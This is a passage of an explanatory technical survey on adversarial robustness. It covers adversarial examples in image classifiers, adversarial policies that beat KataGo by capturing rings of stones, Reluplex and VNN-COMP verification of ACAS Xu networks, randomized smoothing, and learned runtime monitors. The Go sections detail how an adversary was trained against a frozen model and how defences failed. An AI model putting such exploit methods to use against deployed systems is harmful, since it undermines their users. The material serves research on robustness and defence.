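A different theorem, from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), covers images whose colour values lie between 0 and 1. It allows the data to be uneven, but its limit becomes useless if a class is packed into too small a part of the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how tightly photographs are packed. They estimated the volume of a class in n dimensions as e^(−λn), where a larger λ means tighter packing. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. With values like these, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of an adversarial example is above some negative number, which is no guarantee at all. (To have enough images for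 the estimate, the team added many altered copies of each photograph, so the volumes are rough.)

Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the same seed photographs at 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, and measured the change needed to fool each one on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust classifier at each size, the root-mean-square change per colour value fell from about 6.6 steps out of 255 at the lower resolution to about 1.7 at the higher. The total Euclidean length of the change rose from about 2.9 to 4.6 because the larger images have 39 times as many values, but the change per value is a better guide to whether people would notice. They leave open whether the photographs or the design of the networks caused the difference.

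*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small volume. The seed photographs are tightly packed and appear to meet this condition, so a robust classifier may be possible for them, but the classes must also be far enough apart. Researchers can calculate that separation for spheres and boxes, but they have no practical way to check it for real photographs.

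## Legal Go positions that defeat superhuman programs

The rules of the board game Go leave no doubt about who has won, and computer programs play it far better than people on average. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes the open-source program KataGo as stronger still. Yet an opponent that plays like a beginner can beat KataGo in almost every game using only legal moves.

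In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability (its policy) and estimates the chance of winning (its value). KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the policy to match the results of the search, and the value to match who won.

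The search builds a tree of positions. Each visit starts at the current position, follows moves down the tree and adds one new position at the end. On KataGo's turns, the search follows the move c with the highest

V(c) + α P(c) √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after c, P(c) is the policy's probability for c, and n(c) is the number of positions examined after c. N is the number of positions examined from the position where the move is being chosen, including that position. The second term, weighted by a constant α, directs the search towards promising moves it has examined little. On the opponent's turns, the search uses a mirrored formula that favours the moves worst for KataGo. After the search, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

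In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any person with more than 128 visits per move.

Search can correct the network's errors, but it relies on the same network. Suppose the search has examined 1,000 positions after a move, and the opponent has captured a vital group in 10 of them. If the network gives KataGo a 1% chance of winning in those 10 and wrongly gives it 99% in the rest, the average is still 98%. More visits help because the search gradually concentrates on the opponent's best replies, but it has to look far enough ahead to find the capture.

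### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searches ahead, it samples KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy. It therefore plans against the moves KataGo is likely to play, which may be far from the best replies.

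This attack is grey-box because the attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters or gradients.

The adversary started with random parameters and would have lost every game against the full program, so the team first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. After reaching the strongest network, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move, requiring the adversary to reach a 75% win rate before most steps.

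Training the adversary took about a million games and the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

### How the adversary captures a ring of stones

The adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring. Wang and colleagues analyse a typical game in which the adversary played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

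1. The adversary opened with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90%.
2. From move 20, the adversary placed a small group in one quarter of the board, where it looked dead, meaning that KataGo could capture it whenever necessary. Elsewhere it stayed near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.
3. From move 74, it used the dead-looking stones to begin an encirclement. KataGo's stones came to form a ring around them, while other white stones slowly closed in from outside.
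4. Until White's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. After that move, nothing could save it.
5. Play continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not make up the loss.

Even a player with a few months' experience might have found the saving move. In similar games, the small group inside the ring has few liberties, and the defender can capture it.

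KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. A monitor for low confidence would therefore give no useful warning.

To test whether the ring itself causes the error, the team broke the ring in a real position by changing the colour of one stone. The score changed by at most one point and the best moves stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The largest differences inside the network were in a few groups of units in its 26th layer. Later training on ring positions changed the same units.

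David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests that information travels around the ring inside the network without any sign that it has returned to its starting point, so the network counts the same liberties several times. This hypothesis is unconfirmed and has to explain why the error persists although ordinary code already gives the network liberty counts.

### More search helps, but not enough

The table gives the results against the strongest KataGo network at the time. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

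| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so using more would be impractical for a player.

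A Go expert on the team also picked ten positions from lost games in which KataGo had its last chance to win. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. After training against deeper search, however, the adversary set up captures that were further ahead. In a sample of its wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win when KataGo used less search, and 8.4 moves after when it used 10 million visits. KataGo did not find a winning move even with a billion visits in any of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move.

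### An opponent that beginners can beat

A novice on the team beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, which may have weakened its play against people, although Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

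Ratings based on average results do not predict any of this. By the team's estimates, Lee Sedol is about 2,070 points above GnuGo, a program ranked at 10 to 11 kyu, on the Elo scale. Elo predicts that a player d points weaker wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Under the Elo system, a player rated 2,070 points below an opponent is expected to win fewer than 1 in 100,000 games. The adversary ranks below GnuGo, and KataGo with 4,096 visits is stronger than any person, so the gap between them should be larger still. Yet the adversary won 97.3% of the time. This result violates the assumption behind Elo ratings that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

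The adversary also won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either program. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either one.

People can apply the method to other programs more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096, according to the team's page *Human games*. Others have since used the method against several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

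The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts Pelrine at about sixth-dan amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. According to TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*, he told the press that the method was not very hard to learn and that a human opponent would easily spot it.

### An earlier attack that relied on a scoring convention

The team's first adversary won differently. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo otherwise controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules in use, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones, so most of KataGo's territory did not count and it lost.

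This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The attack was much weaker when KataGo used search, and it stopped working at 32 visits.

Critics objected that KataGo had made no real mistake. Human players normally agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them, and under that convention KataGo had already won. It may have passed just as a person would.

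Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play, and that KataGo lost under rules it had trained with and was configured to use. The network receives the rules as part of its input. After its last move, KataGo predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was about to lose by 86.3.

KataGo was wrong by the written rules. But someone who cares about Go as people play it could reasonably regard the result as a technicality, because the two scoring conventions give different correct answers for the same stones. That objection doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, because the adversary captures KataGo's ring of stones and KataGo loses under either convention.

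The passing error was also easy to fix. The team barred KataGo from passing until it had no useful moves left, and the first adversary then lost every game. They trained the cyclic adversary against this patched version, but it also beats the original. The patch weakened KataGo in positions where passing is the only good move.

### Training on the attack positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

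In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The table gives their new adversaries' win rates by KataGo's visits per move. The last column compares each adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the defended network's training.

| Defended network | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Training compared with the network's |
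|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
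| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't rely on a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so a group the adversary seemed to have lost survives. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, so the error isn't due to missing information.

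After Tseng and colleagues reported the two attacks on the December 2023 network, the developer added examples of both to the training. The gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero, and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. The team then gave an older adversary another 293 processor-days of training, and it learned to capture a larger ring. Training on known attacks worked very well against them, but not against new versions that a human player would find just as easy to counter.

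### Repeated rounds and a different network

The second defence was meant to anticipate new attacks. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues first trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played about 18% of its training games in each round against an adversary and the rest against itself. With enough search, the final network beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But at 65,536 visits, it still lost 42% of games to the adversary from the last round, which it had not trained against.

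This defence did make some attacks harder. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training brought little improvement. The defence also seems to have weakened ordinary play somewhat, since the original KataGo beat the defended one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which limited the number of rounds.

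For the third defence, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained the new network from scratch through self-play. The new program should have avoided the weakness if convolutions caused it, but the original adversary still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training, and an adapted version won 78% at 65,536 visits.

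The adversary had much more training than the transformer it attacked. It had received 2,632 processor-days, most of them in the original attack on KataGo, and the transformer only 563, which gives the 467% in the table. The attack's success shows that convolutions are not necessary for the weakness. This makes self-play a more likely explanation, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a deeper transformer or another design would help. They mention a concurrent study by Wu and colleagues in which a network combining convolutional and transformer designs was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

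Tseng and colleagues suggest finding a wider variety of attacks with less compute, or training programs against a population of different opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less compute to look for weaknesses. It searches for varied situations in which a game-playing agent does badly, without training an adversary.

### Whether a tighter specification would exclude the rings

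Ring positions were very rare in ordinary play, so they were at most marginally in-distribution for the first KataGo network. That rarity does not explain why the defended networks lose. In the nine-round defence, almost a fifth of the training games were against adversaries that build rings, and the resulting network still lost to new rings.

Forbidding KataGo from forming a ring with its stones would make it weaker without making it safe. The rule could be enforced, because a short program could detect a ring without knowing whether KataGo was about to make an error, and KataGo itself places the stones that complete the ring. But in one of Pelrine's games, completing the ring was KataGo's best move. KataGo also seems to misjudge some rings with a stone missing, and the gift attack works without a ring.

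### What the Go results imply for other systems

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they infer that many other AI systems are probably vulnerable too. Tseng and colleagues add that an attacker in Go can only choose among legal moves, whereas someone attacking an image classifier or a language model has far more freedom. They argue that if developers can't make a program robust in Go, robustness will probably be harder to achieve in less well-defined tasks.

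This is an argument by comparison, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The programs also share a training method that many other systems do not use. The Go results still show at least that a program can be far better than people on average and make errors that ordinary players would avoid.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes instead that these programs are not superhuman if strong amateurs can beat them. The disagreement is partly about what "superhuman" means. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. A program fails it if, at some point in a game, a person of ordinary skill could take over for a few moves and, without hindsight, consistently do much better. All the programs they tested fail it.

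Others object that ring positions are rare in normal play. That is a good reason not to worry for someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games, but the positions were rare in games where nobody was trying to produce them. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), KataGo's developer says he tested several programs for the weakness when it first came to light, in about 2020 or 2021. Nobody knew then that an opponent could produce such positions in game after game.

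The attackers could also play unlimited games against an unchanging opponent. A company that keeps its program private, limits the number of games and updates it often would be harder to attack automatically, as the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest. But attackers only have to find a method once, on a program that anyone can download. Because Pelrine had learned the method from games against KataGo, he could beat Leela Zero without a million games or access to its network.

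Finally, Go is zero-sum, so the opponent gains from every error, while most people who use an AI system do not want it to fail. The adversary's win rates therefore do not measure how often a system will fail when nobody is attacking it. Yet zero-sum play was also a reason to expect Go programs to be robust, because they train against an opponent that is trying to win, and idealized self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's self-play fell short of this, probably because both sides shared the same weakness, so neither learned to build rings or to punish them. A system trained without an opponent lacks even this partial protection.

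## An aircraft collision-avoidance network whose whole input range can be checked

Go has far too many legal positions for anyone to check how KataGo plays in all of them. But for a small network that takes only five numbers as input, a computer can prove that the network meets a stated requirement for every input in a range, including the values between tested ones.

The best-known example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers computed the best action for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Neural networks that imitate the table need less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to prove properties of these networks.

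### Five numbers in, five advisories out

Each network receives five numbers about the aircraft it is on and another aircraft nearby, called the intruder:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| ρ, distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ, direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | −π to π |
| ψ, heading of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | −π to π |
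| v_own, the aircraft's own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int, the intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

The network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. One advisory, "clear of conflict", means the aircraft can stay on course. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

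Two other quantities determine which of 45 networks the system uses. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the developers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise.

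### A requirement that needs no labels

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. If

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

These inequalities state what is required for infinitely many inputs at once, so nobody has to label the situations one at a time, as people do with photographs. They also use the same quantities that the network receives, so a computer can check them directly.

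The region takes up about one part in 40 million of the full input range, so ten million inputs drawn evenly from that range would probably all miss it. Testers could draw inputs only from inside the region, but they would still leave untested inputs between the ones they drew.

The property is also modest. The two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second if they were at the same altitude, too late for a turn of 3 degrees per second to help much. A network that satisfies the property could still have given bad advice ten seconds earlier, though one that violated it would clearly be faulty.

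### How Reluplex decides a property

Reluplex checks a property by searching for a counterexample, an input within the input bounds whose output breaks the requirement. The property is false if Reluplex finds one and proved if it shows that none can exist.

Without the ReLUs, this would be a system of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method solves quickly. Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases, active and inactive. Trying every combination for 300 ReLUs would mean solving 2^300 (about 10^90) linear problems.

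Reluplex avoids most of these choices by letting a ReLU's input and output disagree for a while and repairing them as it goes. A network with one input x and two ReLUs shows how this works:

h₁ = max(0, p₁), with p₁ = x,

h₂ = max(0, p₂), with p₂ = −x,

y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the property is that y stays below 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for an x in that range with y ≥ 0.5:

1. It starts with every value at 0. The output y is too low, so it raises y to 0.5.
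2. The equation for y no longer holds, so it raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. Now h₁ is 0.5 but p₁ is 0, which breaks the first ReLU. It raises p₁ to 0.5.
4. Because p₁ = x, it sets x to 0.5, which makes p₂ equal to −0.5. The second ReLU correctly outputs 0.

Everything now agrees, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample, and Reluplex never had to choose between active and inactive.

A proof usually does require such choices. Let x range from −1 to 1, and suppose the property is that y stays below 1.2. Taken separately, h₁ and h₂ can each be as high as 1, so these bounds allow y to reach 2 and settle nothing. Reluplex then splits on the first ReLU:

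- If it is active, x is at least 0. Then p₂ is at most 0, so h₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If it is inactive, x is at most 0. Then h₁ = 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case allows y to reach 1.2, so the property is proved. Splitting on one ReLU also settled the second, leaving two cases instead of four. In the much larger aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs likewise often settled all the others. Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

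The worst case is still very slow. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly for every network. Their proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network made of such pieces can represent any puzzle that asks for true or false values satisfying a long list of "at least one of these three" conditions, and such puzzles are known to be hard.

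### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues tested some properties on many of the networks and others on only one. The times are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
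| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
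| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

General-purpose solvers could not have done this. On eight much simpler problems about two of the networks, the best of them solved three within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

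The counterexample to property 8 was a real error. It lay inside the permitted range, and the network's advice there differed from the table it was meant to imitate. The developers had seen the same discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were resolved differently. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so they changed their view of the requirement rather than of the network. A written property removes the need to judge individual inputs, but people still have to decide whether the property is the right requirement.

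The ten properties also don't prove that the aircraft will avoid collisions. That would require a model of how both aircraft move after each advisory, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. The properties don't cover faulty sensors either. If a sensor reports that an intruder 1,600 feet away is 50,000 feet away, the network can output "clear of conflict" without violating any of the properties.

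### What newer verifiers can handle

Property 7 is the one that covers a network's whole input range, and Reluplex ran out of time on it. Newer programs settle it in under two minutes. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the results of seven verifiers on a standard set of problems. The set includes 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three of the verifiers solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. (There are more counterexamples than in 2017 partly because the competition also tests properties 2, 3 and 4 on networks that Katz and colleagues had left out.)

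Most leading verification programs now enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and use graphics processors to carry the resulting bounds through the network. If the final bounds are too loose to prove the property, the programs split the problem into cases and try again.

The table gives the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Task | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
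|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Recognizing indoor objects as the camera moves | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Classifying digits and small photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

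The CIFAR-100 problems are harder than average because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, removed those that a basic method could prove. Even so, verifiers can now handle networks hundreds of times larger than those of ACAS Xu. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next round of results for July 2026, so the best programs may have improved since.

### When rounding undermines a proof

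Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get slightly different scores from the same network.

Rounding can make a proof wrong in two ways. The verifier may round its own calculations, and it may use exact numbers where the aircraft's computer uses rounded ones. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 steps of one kind, Reluplex measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee that they are correct.

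In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice. One scoring accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property when they ran it on their own machine, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The number of answers they counted as wrong or unsupported rose from 0 to 19 for the verifier NNV, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, and stayed at 0 for α,β-CROWN.

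There are reasons besides rounding to doubt a claimed proof. NNV listed 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems as proved, but α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so the two programs contradict each other on at least 19. For larger networks, NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Verifiers can also contain bugs. The competition tests for these with problems that each have a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof of one must be wrong.

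Engineers can allow for rounding errors by proving a slightly stronger property than they need. For property 3, they could require the score for "clear of conflict" to exceed the lowest score by more than the largest possible rounding error. Kaulen and colleagues also hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

### Why nobody can write "stop sign" as bounds on pixels

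For the German sign reader, the equivalent of property 3 would be "if the image contains a stop sign, the answer must be 'stop sign'". The output condition is easy to write, but the input condition is not, because almost any pixel is nearly black in some photographs of stop signs and nearly white in others. Pixel bounds loose enough to admit all of these photographs would also admit nearly every other image, including those with no stop sign.

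More complicated conditions could in principle do better. But a formula that correctly separated images with a stop sign from those without one would itself be a stop-sign classifier, and someone would have to show that it was correct.

Researchers therefore prove properties of small regions around particular photographs. They take a labelled image and require the network's answer to stay the same whenever each colour value changes by at most ε. One set of problems in the competition uses three networks that read German traffic signs, with three photographs for each network and five sizes of ε. Proofs of all 45 problems would cover the surroundings of at most nine photographs, and would not apply to new photographs taken from a car.

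The regions can also be physically small. In the problems with a moving camera, the camera typically moves 0.01 millimetres or rotates 0.00025 degrees.

Proofs also get harder as the region being checked grows, even for ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues tested whether one network's advice stayed the same around five chosen inputs. For one of them, the proof took six seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01 and about four hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

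An image generator avoids the problem of describing photographs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Researchers put a generator in front of it that produces an image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then check the combined network over ranges of these numbers, much as it would for ACAS Xu. Six of the seven verifiers solved all 60 problems of this kind. But the proofs hold only for images the generator can produce, so they don't cover how the aircraft will respond to an oil stain on the taxiway if the generator never draws one.

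### A certified radius from random noise

ImageNet classifiers were long too large for proofs of this kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by changing the classifier. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network f, and returns the most common label:

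g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value.

We can calculate a certified radius for the new classifier g without looking inside f. Suppose f labels a share p of the noisy copies "stop sign", with p above one half. An attacker then adds a change of Euclidean length r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. We need to know the most this could reduce that share.

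Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of this function. If a share p of the noisy copies are on the correct side of a flat boundary, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. After the attack it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r away, so the share falls to

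Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is still above one half, and "stop sign" still wins, as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

When there are more than two labels and the runner-up has a share p_B, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which gives the same result when p_B = 1 − p. No method can certify a larger radius from these shares alone, because some classifier with the same shares would fail just beyond it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that such bounds hold whatever the network's design and whatever the image.

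Take σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that 99% of the noisy copies get the label "stop sign". Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. Now brighten every colour value in a 224 by 224 image by one step out of 255. Nobody would notice, but the change has a length of

√150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52,

so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The classifier may well still be right, but the proof no longer shows that it is. The same radius does cover some changes that are much easier to see, such as turning one colour value from black to full brightness, which has a length of 1.

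More noise gives a larger radius if the network can still recognize the image, and Cohen and colleagues note that larger images can tolerate more noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested ImageNet classifiers with σ as high as 2, where a 99% share would certify a radius of about 4.7. An attacker who changes every value by 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit, makes a change of length 6.1.

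The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. Instead, a program uses a sample of noisy copies to calculate a lower bound on p that is correct with a chosen level of confidence. If it draws 100,000 copies and all of them get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.9 when σ = 0.5. This is the largest radius any image can get from a sample of that size, however reliable the network is.

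### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Unlike robust accuracy, it holds for every attack within that radius, apart from the small chance of an unlucky sample. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet in 2019:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier without an attack |
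|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The last column shows the cost of the noise, which makes images harder to classify even when nobody is attacking.

Newer systems reduce this drawback by cleaning each noisy copy before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, as highly effective for this, even without modification. The cleaning can introduce errors, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trained the classifier to handle them, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25. Because MNIST images have only 784 values, a change of that length could move every value by about 11 steps out of 255, compared with less than one step on a 224 by 224 colour image.

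The largest recent gains warrant more caution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values. Certified accuracy was 86.1% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison, and 81.0% at a radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2%. But the method estimates the effect of noise by treating the network as linear near each image, so the figures are only as reliable as that approximation. An ℓ1 radius of 3.0 is also small, since changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a quarter of one intensity step would reach it.

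Like the proofs for patches, these guarantees start from a labelled photograph. They show that the answer stays the same near an image, but not that the answer was right to begin with. If g labels a faded stop sign "speed limit 50" with a radius of 1.16, the guarantee is that g gives the same wrong label to every image within that radius.

### Domains learned from the model's own successes

If engineers can't write down the conditions under which an image classifier works, they might have a computer learn them. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which using a learned component does not endanger the system. Torfah and Seshia's method learns a monitor that uses a series of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave those conditions, and improves the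 monitor using counterexamples. They tested the method in a case study on automated driving.

Such a monitor can be very useful, because a car that gets a warning in time can slow down or hand control to the driver, and the monitor doesn't need access to the model's internals. But with this definition, "the system is safe inside its ODD" is true whatever the model does. If the model starts to fail in rain, rain is no longer in the ODD. A useful safety claim therefore needs evidence that the monitor detects failures in time, and the monitor is itself a learned model that can be wrong about conditions it wasn't trained on.

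The ACAS Xu properties avoid this circularity because their input ranges were fixed without reference to where the networks succeeded. When a network failed property 8, the developers planned to retrain it, whereas a learned ODD could have excluded the inputs that failed. A developer who uses a learned monitor should therefore also report how much of the originally intended domain remains, and test the monitor on failures not used to train it.

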